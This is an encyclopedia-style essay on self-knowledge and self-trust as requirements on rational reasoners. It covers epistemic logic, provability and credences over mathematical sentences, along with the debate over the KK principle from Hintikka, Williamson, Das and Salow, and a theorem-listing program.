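# Self-knowledge and self-trust as requirements on a rational reasoner

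## The two demands and the tools needed to state them

In epistemology and logic, a reasoner has self-knowledge if it has accurate beliefs about its own present beliefs, and self-trust if it expects its later conclusions to be accurate. A reasoner is anything that holds beliefs and revises them by thinking or observing, which includes people and some computer programs. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave self-knowledge its modern logical form in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Self-trust has a separate history in mathematics, where David Hilbert and others looked for formal systems that could justify their own methods. Both matter most for a bounded reasoner, one with limited time and memory, because it has not drawn every consequence of its beliefs and can still learn by thinking.

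*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It opens with seventeen properties that one might want from any such method, including two it calls introspection and self-trust. Introspection means that a good reasoner who knows something "should also know that she knows it". Self-trust means that a good reasoner working on a hard problem should expect her future beliefs about it to be "more accurate than her current beliefs". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) keeps both and renames introspection "self-knowledge".

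The authors were not sure that self-knowledge should be a requirement. Perhaps a reasoner can have implicit knowledge, which she has without knowing that she has it, and it is hard to say what mistake she is making. The requirement also applies to the knowledge it produces. If she knows that 1 = 1, she must know that she knows it, then know that she knows that she knows it, and so on with no obvious place to stop. The authors had no such doubts about self-trust. They observed that human mathematicians manage to trust their future reasoning fairly well most of the time.

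They also call self-trust the stronger of the two demands. Self-knowledge requires a reasoner to describe her own beliefs accurately, so she can meet it while nearly certain of a falsehood, as long as she knows that she is nearly certain. Self-trust requires her to connect beliefs she does not yet hold, and cannot inspect, with the truth. "Stronger" here has to mean "more demanding", because self-trust does not entail self-knowledge. Someone can be confident of solving a problem by Friday while having only a muddled idea of what she thinks about it today.

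Either demand raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Is it part of rationality, so that a reasoner who fails it has gone wrong? Is it consistent, or would a reasoner who met it end up in contradiction? Can a computable reasoner, one whose beliefs a program could work out, meet it? The answers can differ. For instance, Hutter and colleagues defined a consistent assignment of probabilities to logical sentences with much to recommend it, but Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no algorithm can even approximate it. The worry about implicit knowledge concerns only rationality, and it would remain even if a program could know all its own knowledge without any extra computation. A proof of inconsistency would show that no reasoner, computable or not, can meet the demand without contradiction, which makes it odd to keep calling the demand a requirement of rationality.

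One example illustrates both demands. Each day, a program adds theorems to a list, deriving them from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. It also writes down credences, degrees of belief between 0 and 1, for sentences it has not yet settled. Someone asks it whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7. A long enough computation would find the digit, but the program will not finish it for an unimaginable number of days. If it has no shortcut for predicting the digits of π, a sensible credence is about 0.1. (Garrabrant and colleagues remark that they would distrust a reasoner who felt almost sure, for no reason, that this digit was a 9.) The questioner then asks whether the program's credence in that sentence is above 0.05 today, and whether it will be closer to the truth after another million days of work. To answer, the program needs beliefs about a program, namely itself.

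### Operators for knowledge and belief

Epistemic logic, which began in its present form with Hintikka's book, uses Kφ for "the reasoner knows that φ" and Bφ for "the reasoner believes that φ". The sentence φ may contain these operators, so KKφ means that the reasoner knows that she knows that φ. The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Kφ is true in a world if φ is true in every world compatible with the information the reasoner has there.

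The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) illustrates this with Zoe, who can hear a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. The yard may also contain a dog that never barks. Her information fits two worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows that there is a hen because both worlds contain one, but she does not know that there is a dog because only one world does. Since her information is the same in either world, she also knows that she knows about the hen, and knows that she does not know about the dog.

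Zoe knows exactly what she knows because of how the example relates the worlds to each other. Each axiom in the table below, except distribution, corresponds to a condition on that relation. In the last column, one world "sees" another if the second is compatible with what the reasoner knows in the first. Replacing K with B in the formulas gives candidate principles for belief.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on worlds |
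|---|---|---|---|
| K, distribution | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | Knowing an implication and its first half brings knowledge of its second half | None |
| T, truth | Kφ → φ | Only truths count as knowledge | Every world sees itself |
| D, consistency | Kφ → ¬K¬φ | Nobody knows both a sentence and its negation | Every world sees some world |
| 4, positive introspection (the KK principle) | Kφ → KKφ | If one knows φ, one knows that one knows φ | If w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u |
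| 5, negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If one does not know φ, one knows that one does not know φ | If w sees v and u, then v sees u |

The logic also has a rule of inference called necessitation: if φ is a theorem of the logic, then so is Kφ. The rule applies only to theorems, unlike the formula φ → Kφ, which would mean that the reasoner knows every truth. Even so, necessitation and distribution together produce logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of one's beliefs. The π program is far from logically omniscient. The value of the digit follows from axioms the program already accepts, so a logically omniscient program would have known it from the start.

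All the standard systems include distribution and necessitation. S4 adds truth (T) and positive introspection (4). S5 adds truth and negative introspection (5), and positive introspection also holds in it because the conditions for T and 5 together guarantee the condition for 4. KD45 has consistency and both kinds of introspection but not truth, so it suits belief, since people believe false things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi (in a 1995 book) and many others use S5 for knowledge and KD45 for belief. Hintikka accepted positive introspection for knowledge but rejected negative introspection, which puts him closest to S4.

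KD45 links the two demands because complete introspection brings with it trust in one's present beliefs, one sentence at a time, even though some of those beliefs may be false. For any sentence φ, if the reasoner believes φ, she also believes the weaker claim "if I believe φ, then φ". If she does not believe φ, negative introspection has her believe that she does not, so she believes the same conditional because she takes its "if" part to be false. Positive introspection alone does not have this effect. KD45 also has no bearing on tomorrow's beliefs, since its operator carries no date.

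### Sentences and proofs as numbers

K and B are undefined symbols, and their axioms don't describe how a reasoner arrives at its beliefs. If the reasoner is a program, mathematical sentences can describe that process. Garrabrant and colleagues use ordinary mathematical sentences about the program's own computation instead of special operators. Arithmetic is about numbers, so sentences and proofs must first be encoded as numbers.

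Kurt Gödel devised the method, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* sets out its steps. Each symbol of the language gets a number, and basic number theory lets us code a sequence of numbers as a single number. If "0" has the number 1 and "=" has the number 2, the sentence "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1, which can be coded as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factoring 90 recovers the sentence. A proof is a sequence of sentences, so it gets a number in the same way.

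Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check, so there is a formula Prf(x, y) that holds exactly when x is the number of a proof of the sentence numbered y. The provability predicate is the formula "there is an x such that Prf(x, y)". Logicians abbreviate it with a box borrowed from modal logic, so that □φ means that the system can prove φ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, modal logic captures exactly what many theories of arithmetic can express, by propositional means, about their own provability predicate. If the π program's search is exhaustive, □φ amounts to the claim that the search will eventually reach a proof of φ.

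Whenever the system proves φ, it can also prove □φ by exhibiting the proof and checking it. If φ has no proof, the system can confirm for each individual number that it is not the number of a proof of φ, but may still be unable to prove ¬□φ, which is a claim about all numbers. So a proof system has a form of positive introspection but no general counterpart for negative introspection.

The box also lets us state the difference between the two demands exactly. Self-knowledge becomes □φ → □□φ, and Peano arithmetic proves every sentence of that form. Self-trust becomes □φ → φ, or "if I can prove φ, then φ". The collection of all such statements is the soundness schema. Garrabrant and colleagues take this schema as the deductive version of self-trust, and note that by a theorem of Gödel's, any sufficiently strong system that proves even the instance where φ is a contradiction is inconsistent.

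Theorems of that kind depend on one more tool, the diagonal lemma, which lets a formal language build sentences that speak about themselves. For any formula A(x) with one open place, there is a sentence D such that the system proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝), where ⌜D⌝ is the number of D. The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* works by putting a formula's own number into it:

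1. Let B(x) be the formula "putting the number x into the formula numbered x gives a sentence whose number has property A".
2. B(x) is itself a formula, so it has a number. Call it k.
3. Put k into B(x), and call the resulting sentence D.
4. D is true exactly when putting k into the formula numbered k gives a sentence whose number has property A. But the formula numbered k is B(x), and putting k into it gives D. So D is true exactly when the number of D has property A, and the system can prove this equivalence.

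Gödel's own example uses the property "has no proof". The lemma then supplies a sentence G for which the system proves G ↔ ¬□G. If the system also proved G, it would prove both □G, by checking the proof, and ¬□G, from the equivalence. A consistent system therefore never proves G. People often read G as asserting its own unprovability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this reading, since the lemma guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not that they have the same meaning. The argument above needs only the equivalence. The lemma also applies to properties such as "the program's credence in the sentence with this number is below one half".

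### Credence and expectation

Resolving uncertainty about a coin toss requires looking at the coin, while uncertainty about a digit of π can be resolved by thought alone. Standard probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since anything implies a mathematical truth, so an ideal probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same law requires the probability that it is to be 0. The program's sensible answer of 0.1 breaks the rules in both cases. I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950. A theory of credence for bounded reasoners must therefore start from a weaker standard.

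$P_n(\varphi)$ is the program's credence in φ on day $n$. The expectation of an unknown quantity is the average of its possible values, each weighted by the credence that it is the true one. With a credence of 0.1 for each possible digit, the program's expectation for the 10¹⁰⁰th digit is 4.5.

A bounded reasoner complicates even this. It may not yet have worked out that a quantity has only one value, and could be fully confident both that it lies between 0.8 and 0.9 and that it lies between 0.9 and 1. Adding up lower endpoints weighted by credence would then give 1.7 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this with a different sum. For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1, and a precision of $k$ steps, they define

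$$E(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{1}{k}\, P\!\left(X > \tfrac{i}{k}\right),$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. If $X$ is the digit divided by ten and $k$ is 10, the credences in the sum run 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0, and the result is 0.45, in agreement with the simple average.

The program's credence on a given day is also the output of a computation, so it too has an expectation. If $E_n$ is expectation on day $n$, then $E_n(P_n(\varphi))$ is the program's estimate of its own current credence, and self-knowledge requires that estimate to be close to $P_n(\varphi)$. Self-trust concerns the credence on some later day. Let φ be the sentence that the digit is a 7, and let day $N$ be the day the computation finishes. Today the program gives φ a credence of 0.1. It expects that on day $N$ its credence will be 1 if the digit is a 7 and 0 if it is not, so its expected later credence is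 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, the same as today's. But if error is the squared distance between credence and truth, the expected error of today's credence is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and the expected error on day $N$ is 0. The program can therefore expect to be more accurate later without expecting its credence to move in any particular direction. This calculation assumes the program expects that on day $N$ the computation will come out right and that it will believe the result, but the definition of expectation does not require it to expect either.

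## Must a reasoner who knows something know that she knows it?

Hintikka thought that someone who knows something must know that she knows it, though only in a demanding sense of "know". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs his 1962 defence of this principle using a clarification he published in 1970. In the demanding sense, a person knows p only if her evidence for p is conclusive, meaning that once she has it, no further inquiry could give her a reason to stop believing p. If her evidence left open that she does not know p, further inquiry could in principle reveal that she does not know it. Because people should not believe what they do not know, this discovery would give her a reason to stop believing p, so her evidence would not be conclusive. Conclusive evidence for p must therefore rule out that she does not know p, which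 allows her to know that she knows it.

By keeping to this demanding sense, Hintikka avoided the obvious counterexamples, which concern the everyday concept of knowledge. A dog can know where its food is without having the concept of knowledge, and most people who claim to know something would balk at "I know that I know that I know it". Few beliefs meet the demanding standard, and Hintikka did not recommend it. He took from Karl Popper the idea that philosophers and scientists should keep inquiry going, and complained that conclusive evidence would act as a "discussion stopper". But many philosophers used the demanding sense, and he wanted them to see what it implied.

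More recent defenders apply KK to ordinary knowledge, but most weaken it to allow for people who have never considered the matter. They claim only that anyone who knows p is in a position to know that she knows it. Das and Salow, in *Transparency and the KK Principle*, allow for further exceptions. Someone may be able to dial a friend's number that she cannot otherwise recall. Someone else may remember that Germany won the 2014 World Cup but start to doubt her memory when she asks herself whether she really knows it. Das and Salow point out that the same kinds of exception affect closure, the principle that a person is in a position to know the obvious consequences of what she knows. They see no reason to give up a suitably qualified version of closure because of these exceptions.

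The main motive for defending KK is how odd it sounds to deny it of oneself, as in "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is." If KK fails, someone could know that it is raining without being in a position to know that she knows, and she would apparently be entitled to say this. Daniel Greco has argued for KK along these lines. Kevin Dorst, in *Abominable KK Failures* (2019), argued that failures of KK would also license the even worse-sounding "If I don't know that it's raining, it's raining."

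Objections to KK often start from theories that make knowledge depend on facts the knower may be unaware of. Reliabilists hold that knowledge is roughly true belief that comes from a reliable process. A person can form a belief through a reliable process without knowing anything about that process, so she may have no way to find out that her belief counts as knowledge. However, a reliabilist could still accept KK by adding that people only know things through processes they understand, and an opponent of reliabilism could reject KK because people sometimes misjudge even their own minds. The most influential argument against KK does not depend on a particular theory of knowledge.

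### A tree 666 inches tall

Timothy Williamson presented that argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He judges heights by eye fairly well, but not to the inch. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, set out what Williamson assumes about him:

- Start: Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall.
- Known margin: for each whole number i, Magoo knows that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.
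- Closure: Magoo knows whatever follows logically from things he knows.
- KK: if Magoo knows something, he knows that he knows it.
- Truth: if Magoo knows something, it is true.

The known margin is easier to accept when turned round. If the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo does not know that it is not 665 inches tall, because anyone who could tell that by looking would have much better eyesight than he has. The same goes for every other height, and Magoo knows this because he knows roughly how good his eyes are. The argument then runs as follows:

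1. Magoo knows that the tree is not 3 inches tall (start).
2. He knows that he knows this (KK).
3. He knows that if he knows the tree is not 3 inches tall, it is not 4 inches tall (known margin).
4. So he knows that the tree is not 4 inches tall (closure).
5. Repeating steps 2 to 4 with 4 in place of 3, he knows that the tree is not 5 inches tall, and so on.

After 663 rounds he knows that the tree is not 666 inches tall. The truth premise then implies that the tree is not 666 inches tall, which contradicts its actual height of 666 inches.

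Williamson rejects KK as the least plausible of the premises. Real people are not logically omniscient, but that is a weak reason to reject closure instead, since Magoo only has to draw 663 very short inferences. Williamson also doubts that poor logic could rescue KK, and remarks in a later paper, *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry*, that if even an ideal logician violates KK, the rest of us can hardly hope to do better. The argument is not a version of the paradox of the heap, in which removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. A heap-style premise would be "if the tree is not i inches tall, it is not i + 1 inches tall", which nobody should accept. The known margin has "if he knows" in its first half, so its instances cannot be chained together without KK.

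Das and Salow use smaller numbers to illustrate how KK could fail. Suppose that whenever Magoo judges a tree to be at least a certain height, he could easily have judged the same of a tree up to 5 inches shorter. If a tree is 100 inches tall, the most he can know is that it is at least 95 inches tall. But for all he knows it is 98 inches tall, in which case the most he could know is that it is at least 93. So he knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall without knowing that he knows it. He knows that he knows it is at least 90 inches tall, and adding a third "knows" lowers the figure to 85. In terms of possible worlds, Magoo can't rule out the 95-inch world when he is in the 100-inch world, and he can't rule out the 90-inch world when he is in the 95-inch world, but he can rule out the 90-inch world when he is in the 100-inch world. This violates the condition on worlds that corresponds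 to KK.

Some philosophers think knowledge is lost across iterations in the same way in the surprise examination paradox. A teacher announces an exam on a day the pupils will not be able to predict. The pupils reason that it cannot be on the last day of term, because by the evening before they would know it was coming. They then exclude the second-to-last day in the same way, and so on back to the first. To exclude the second-to-last day, they need to know that their reasoning about the last day works. To exclude the day before that, they need to know that they know this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry recommends this diagnosis because people find the reasoning convincing for the last day or two and hopeless by the tenth day back. The diagnosis explains the paradox only if the pupils' knowledge runs out after a few iterations, which KK rules out.

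### Slowly warming up

Williamson also has a more general argument. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is in it. Feeling cold seems as good a candidate as any. The weaker version of KK implies that knowing is luminous.

Imagine a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is in a position to know it, she does know it. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, divides the morning into milliseconds and lists four claims that cannot all be true:

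- Luminosity: whenever she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin: if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, then she does feel cold at the next.
- Beginning: she feels cold at dawn.
- End: she does not feel cold at noon.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows that she does, and by the margin premise she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating this step for every millisecond of the morning implies that she feels cold at noon. But the example stipulates that she feels cold at dawn and not at noon, so either luminosity or the margin premise must be rejected. A parallel argument applies to any condition that people enter or leave gradually, and knowing seems to be such a condition, as when a memory fades.

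Williamson supports the margin premise with safety, the principle that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, found a gap in this argument. The woman might stop believing that she feels cold at the very millisecond she stops feeling cold, and so never believe it falsely. Srinivasan fills the gap with the empirical claim that creatures like us tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. For example, someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot is disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. So even if the woman's belief stops on time, it lasts a moment too long in a very similar possible case. Her belief in the final millisecond of feeling cold is true, but she could easily have held it falsely.

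Berker and others respond that feeling cold may be partly a matter of believing that one feels cold, so that neither occurs without the other. Srinivasan then turns from belief to confidence, using the example of Henrietta, who watches glasses drain and believes that a glass is at least half empty exactly when it is. Henrietta counts as believing something once she is 80% confident of it, and her confidence climbs steeply as the glass approaches the halfway point. Just before the glass is half empty, she is already 79% confident that it is. Srinivasan argues that this high confidence in a falsehood prevents her from knowing that the glass is half empty a moment later, when it is. Readers who think that Henrietta could hardly be more reliable will disagree. But even if they are right about feeling cold, that does little to support KK, because believing that one knows something is plainly not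 the same as knowing it. Defenders of the reply about feeling cold, such as Brian Weatherson and Earl Conee, concede that it is unlikely to save the principle.

Rejecting safety looks more promising. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone drinking pure water beside a stranger who would have poisoned it had she not just won the lottery. The drinker seems to know that the water is pure, even though this belief could easily have been false. But even if they are right, the margin premise still has some appeal apart from safety. If the woman does not feel cold at one millisecond, and has noticed no change since the millisecond before, it is hard to see how she could have known that she felt cold at the earlier one.

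### What one knows just by looking

Sharon and Spectre defend KK by arguing that the known margin should cover only what Magoo knows just by looking, since his weak eyesight is what justifies the premise. If the margin applied to all of his knowledge, nobody could ever know how tall a tree is. Someone who has measured a tree and knows that it is 101 inches tall also knows that it is not 100 inches tall, and the margin would then imply that it is not 101.

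With that restriction, the argument stops after one round. Magoo knows by looking that the tree is not 3 inches tall, and infers that it is not 4 inches tall. He knows the second fact partly by inference, so the restricted margin does not apply to it, and he cannot exclude 5 inches in the same way. In 2009 Jérôme Dokic and Paul Égré likewise separated perceptual from reflective knowledge, and held that reflective knowledge does not need a margin. Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, similarly holds that a margin principle describes the knowledge that one inexact observation produces, and not everything the observer knows.

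Williamson could widen the margin premise to cover whatever Magoo knows by looking or by reasoning from what he sees. Sharon and Spectre reply that poor eyesight is no reason to accept the wider premise, and that a defender of KK could reasonably drop it first. Keeping the restricted premise has an odd result, because Magoo can then learn something about the tree that he could not see, by reflecting on his eyesight. Suppose that 600 inches is the greatest height below the tree's own that he can exclude by looking. By KK he knows that he can exclude it by looking, and by the restricted margin premise he infers that the tree is not 601 inches tall either. Sharon and Spectre accept that reasoning about his eyesight can extend what he knows, and the one-inch gain involves no contradiction.

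The 100-inch tree is a harder case because it doesn't assume that Magoo knows his own margin. He knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall, and believes that he knows it. He could easily have held the same belief about his knowledge in front of a 98-inch tree, where it would have been false. Das and Salow find it unclear whether Dokic and Égré think that reflective beliefs don't have to be safe, or that they can be safe without a margin. A defender of KK has to argue for one of these claims.

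### Normal conditions and the edge of the range

Robert Stalnaker rejects the margin premise even for perception. He and Greco understand knowledge as a flow of information. When conditions are normal, an observer's state carries information about what she observes, and she is in a position to know whatever is true in every normal case in which she is in that state.

Salow's *Iterated Knowledge Isn't Better Knowledge* illustrates the disagreement with an example. You count the people in a lecture room and get 350, but you know that you often miscount slightly. Suppose the margin is 5. On Williamson's approach, if your count was off by x, you know only that the true number is within x + 5 of 350. So if your count was perfect, you know that there are between 345 and 355 people. But for all you know, the true number is 355, in which case you would know only that it is between 340 and 360. You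 therefore don't know that you know the narrower range, and KK fails. On an account like Stalnaker's, counts are normally off by 5 at most, and whenever conditions are normal, a count of 350 lets you know that there are between 345 and 355 people. You know this however far off you were within that range, so you also know that you know it.

A drawback of this view is that if there are actually 355 people, you know that there are not 356, although your counting is nowhere near good enough to tell 355 from 356. A compromise would be to make the margin smaller when the miscount is larger, as in models that Salow mentions and that he and Jeremy Goodman have defended. But shrinking it a little is not enough to restore KK in the lecture room. For that, the margin has to shrink by one for each additional person in the miscount, which leaves no margin when the count is off by 5. This is Stalnaker's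 picture again, so anyone who accepts KK here has to accept that in some cases you can rule out a number right next to the true one.

Williamson objects that the appeal to normal conditions is circular. The observer knows that she knows only if what is normal is also normally normal. When women had recently begun to vote, it was normal for them to vote, but it was not yet normal for this to be normal. What counts as normal light or normal eyesight can also change. If something can be normal without being normally normal, and knowledge is defined in terms of normality, then someone may know something without knowing that she knows it.

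### Looking at the world to find out what one knows

Das and Salow instead try to explain how people find out that they know things. Suppose someone wonders before a holiday whether to take her address book. She recalls where each of her friends lives and concludes that she knows all the addresses. She has answered a question about her own knowledge by thinking about her friends. Alex Byrne formulated the rule she seems to be using as "If p, believe that you know that p". In his terminology, she follows the rule if she applies it to something she knows, and merely tries to follow it if she applies it to something she only believes. Following the rule always produces a true belief, because anyone who follows it knows p.

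To count as knowledge, the new belief must be safe as well as true. Magoo knows that the 100-inch tree is at least 95 inches tall, and by following the rule he comes to believe that he knows it. If the tree had been 98 inches tall, his belief that it was at least 95 inches tall would have been true but not knowledge, and he could have tried to follow the rule and falsely concluded that he knew it. Whether this possibility makes his actual belief unsafe depends on what Das and Salow call its basis, because safety only concerns false beliefs that one might have formed on the same basis. If someone forms a belief by hearing a reliable doorbell, it does not matter that a confused housemate might have told her the same thing falsely. If the basis of Magoo's belief is following the rule, the 98-inch case is irrelevant, because there he only tries to follow it. If the basis is trying to follow the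 rule, the 98-inch case counts, and KK fails.

Das and Salow take the basis of the belief to be following the rule. This risks making safety too easy to achieve, since following a rule means, by definition, starting from knowledge. They recognise that nobody has firm intuitions about what a basis is, so they impose general constraints. For example, if following a rule is the basis here, it must also be the basis for beliefs formed by every other inferential rule, including "If the doorbell rings, believe that someone is at the door". This prevents them from adopting a special standard just for self-knowledge, but it does not explain why a belief formed in front of the 98-inch tree, by a process that would feel the same to Magoo, should be irrelevant to how reliable he is.

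### An unmarked clock

Williamson's more recent argument against KK does not assume a fixed margin for error, or that the observer knows how good her eyesight is. She looks from a distance at a round, unmarked clock face with a single hand. If the hand points straight up, she can see that it is not pointing straight down, but she could not detect a turn of one degree. The set of possibilities has the same symmetry as the clock. For any situation she could be in, there is another just like it except that everything relevant, including any quirks of her eyesight, has been rotated by some angle.

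If she cannot exclude a turn of one degree from where the hand is, then by symmetry she could not exclude a further degree if the hand were already there, and 180 such steps reach the bottom of the dial. KK requires that if one possibility is open to her, anything that would be open to her there is open to her now. So under KK she could not exclude that the hand points straight down, even though she can plainly see that it doesn't. The proof in Williamson's paper works for any angle she cannot detect, given that a smaller turn is never easier to detect than a larger one. It still works if she judges positions near the top and bottom better than those at the sides, as long as there is another possible situation in which this bias is turned along with the hand. The restriction to what one knows by looking does not block the argument, because the argument has no premise about what she knows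 of her own margin of error.

The clock also creates a problem for Das and Salow. If two beliefs each have the same basis as a third, they have the same basis as each other. Applied evenly round the dial, such a relation either groups all the positions together or separates every one of them. Neither result helps in judging reliability, which requires comparing the observer's belief with the one she would have had after a turn of one degree, but not after a half turn. Williamson suggests replacing sameness of basis with similarity. But a series of similar cases can lead to dissimilar ones, so the argument for KK no longer works.

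Stalnaker and Greco can reply that the observer is in a slightly different state for each position of the hand, and that she is always in a position to know which state she is in. She can then exclude the situation one degree away, because she would be in a different state there. Williamson thinks that this gives her far too much self-knowledge. Even if her brain contained a perfect image of the clock, she would still have to read it, just as she has to measure her blood pressure although her body carries exact information about it. He also points out that, on their view, she would satisfy negative introspection too under normal conditions, and so would know precisely where her knowledge ended. The two sides disagree about whether being in a particular internal state is enough to put someone in a position to know that she is in it. Williamson's examples suggest that for human observers it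 isn't.

### Whether more iterations make knowledge better

If KK fails, a person may know some things without knowing that she knows them, while she knows that she knows others, perhaps through many iterations. The number of iterations might seem to measure how good her knowledge is. Williamson and Moritz Schulz have suggested that when the stakes are high, people need more iterations before they act on what they know. Matthew Benton has suggested that asserting something without knowing that one knows it is careless. That would explain, without assuming KK, what is wrong with "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is."

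*Iterated Knowledge* (Goldstein 2024) is about what Goldstein calls omega knowledge. A person omega knows p if she knows it, knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Goldstein considers this the strongest kind of knowledge, and is sympathetic to the view that people should assert, act on and be certain of only what they omega know. One of his reasons is that rules seem to generate further rules. If you may assert something only if you know it, then perhaps you may assert it only if you know that you know it, and so on without end.

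Goldstein rejects KK, so he must explain in some other way how people can have omega knowledge of ordinary facts. One of his proposals is that if someone knows that she knows something, she has omega knowledge of it. Knowledge could then fail to iterate only at the first step. He also uses Fragility, a principle weaker than KK, to explain the odd assertions. If any of these proposals works, the oddness of saying that one knows something but doesn't know that one knows it is not much evidence for KK.

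Salow argues that additional iterations don't make knowledge any better. In the lecture room example, you counted 350 people and the true number is 350. On Williamson's approach, you know that there are at most 355 people, but you don't know that you know it. You then ask a completely trustworthy oracle whether you miscounted by between 1 and 5, and it answers that you did not. You knew from your count that the number was between 345 and 355, and the oracle has ruled out every number in that range except 350, so you now know that there are exactly 350 people. You also know how your counting works and that the oracle is trustworthy, so you can apply the same reasoning to what you know, and then to what you know that you know. Your knowledge that there are at most 355 people now has a great many iterations.

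It is no better than before. The oracle would have given the same answer if there had been 356 people, or 360, so its answer is no evidence that there are at most 355. If you were the fire-safety officer and the room had a limit of 355, you would have as much reason to count again as you did before. Salow compares this to skydiving with a main parachute and a backup. Suppose a guardian angel removes every pack in which exactly one parachute is faulty. Anyone with two working parachutes is now safely safe, because she could not easily have had a pack with just one faulty parachute. But the angel leaves the packs in which both are faulty, so skydiving is no safer than it was.

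Salow himself notes that the oracle's answer might destroy your knowledge that there are between 345 and 355 people, because it excludes many of the cases in which your original belief was right. On a bell-shaped distribution he supplies, conditioning on the answer would lower the probability of that range from about 92% to about 61%. He therefore changes the question, so that the oracle tells you that you did not overcount and that you did not miscount by between 1 and 7. The probability of the original range then rises to about 94%, and you gain many iterations of the knowledge that there are at most 358 people, again without new evidence for it. He constructs similar cases for each of Goldstein's theories, in which someone goes from plain knowledge to omega knowledge of a claim that has become no better to assert or act on.

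Salow draws from this an argument for KK. Suppose rules about assertion and action generate further rules, as Goldstein and Benton suggest. If KK fails, more iterations should make knowledge better, but the oracle example indicates that they do not. If KK is true, anyone who knows something satisfies all the further rules, and the false prediction disappears. Someone who doubts that the rules generate further rules can accept the oracle example, say that plain knowledge is enough for assertion, and still reject KK. She then needs another explanation of why it is so odd to say "It is raining, but I take no stance on whether I know that it is."

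### A reasoner that can look up its beliefs

Most of the premises against KK come from human eyesight and feelings of cold, and some of them fail for a reasoner that reads its beliefs from an exact internal record. Srinivasan accepts that such creatures are possible. If Henrietta's confidence jumped from 0% to 80% at the moment the glass became half empty, the glass's being half empty would be a luminous condition for her. Physical systems rarely jump like this, but digital memory is built to do so. In the program that lists theorems of arithmetic, a sentence is either on the list or not, and the program has no near-belief in it just before adding it.

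Williamson's warning about the image in the brain still applies, because the program has to read the list. But if it reads the list without error, it can distinguish a list that contains a sentence from the most similar list that does not, so the margin premise fails for its beliefs about its own beliefs. Positive and negative introspection can then both hold for what it believes, at least where the sentences are not about the program's own beliefs.

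However, a record of beliefs does not show which of them count as knowledge. If the program were connected to a camera with Magoo's 5-inch margin and the camera were pointed at the 100-inch tree, the record would contain the entry "at least 95 inches", and the program could read that entry perfectly. But it could easily have had the same entry in front of a 98-inch tree, where the entry would have been true but not knowledge. The starting premise, the truth premise and the margin for perception would all hold as they did for Magoo, and closure would hold to the extent that the program drew the relevant inferences. An exact record therefore does not rescue KK for what the program learns through the camera, unless Stalnaker or Das and Salow are right about Magoo as well.

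For theorems, the answer depends on what knowing a theorem requires. If it requires only truth and a proof, KK holds for each theorem on the list, because the program has the theorem and a proof it can check, and can prove that it has both. If it also requires that the program's method of proof could not easily have led it to a falsehood, then to know that it knows a theorem, the program must know a general fact about that method, and that fact is not on the list of what it has proved so far.

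## What introspection costs a reasoner with limited resources

The program that lists theorems can read its list perfectly, but on any given day it has written down only a small part of what follows from its axioms. The possible-worlds model of knowledge does not allow for this gap. In that model, a reasoner knows whatever is true in every world compatible with her information. Suppose she knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. The laws of logic hold in every possible world, so ψ is true wherever φ is, and she knows ψ too. She also knows every tautology, since tautologies are true in every possible world.

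Changing which worlds are accessible from which doesn't help. In *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of their 1995 textbook, Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi prove that such a change can remove introspection but not knowledge of tautologies and of logical consequences. In one of their examples, Fred's wife Harriet told him that she was visiting Alice. He has forgotten this and thinks she may have said that she was visiting her brother Bob. He would have remembered her saying that, because she and Bob had just had a fight. So Fred does not know that she said Bob, but he also fails to rule out a world in which he does know it, and negative introspection fails. He could correct this by thinking briefly about his own memory. He hasn't done so, yet in the model he knows every theorem of logic. The π program, by contrast, is excellent at reading its own beliefs and poor at drawing consequences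 from them.

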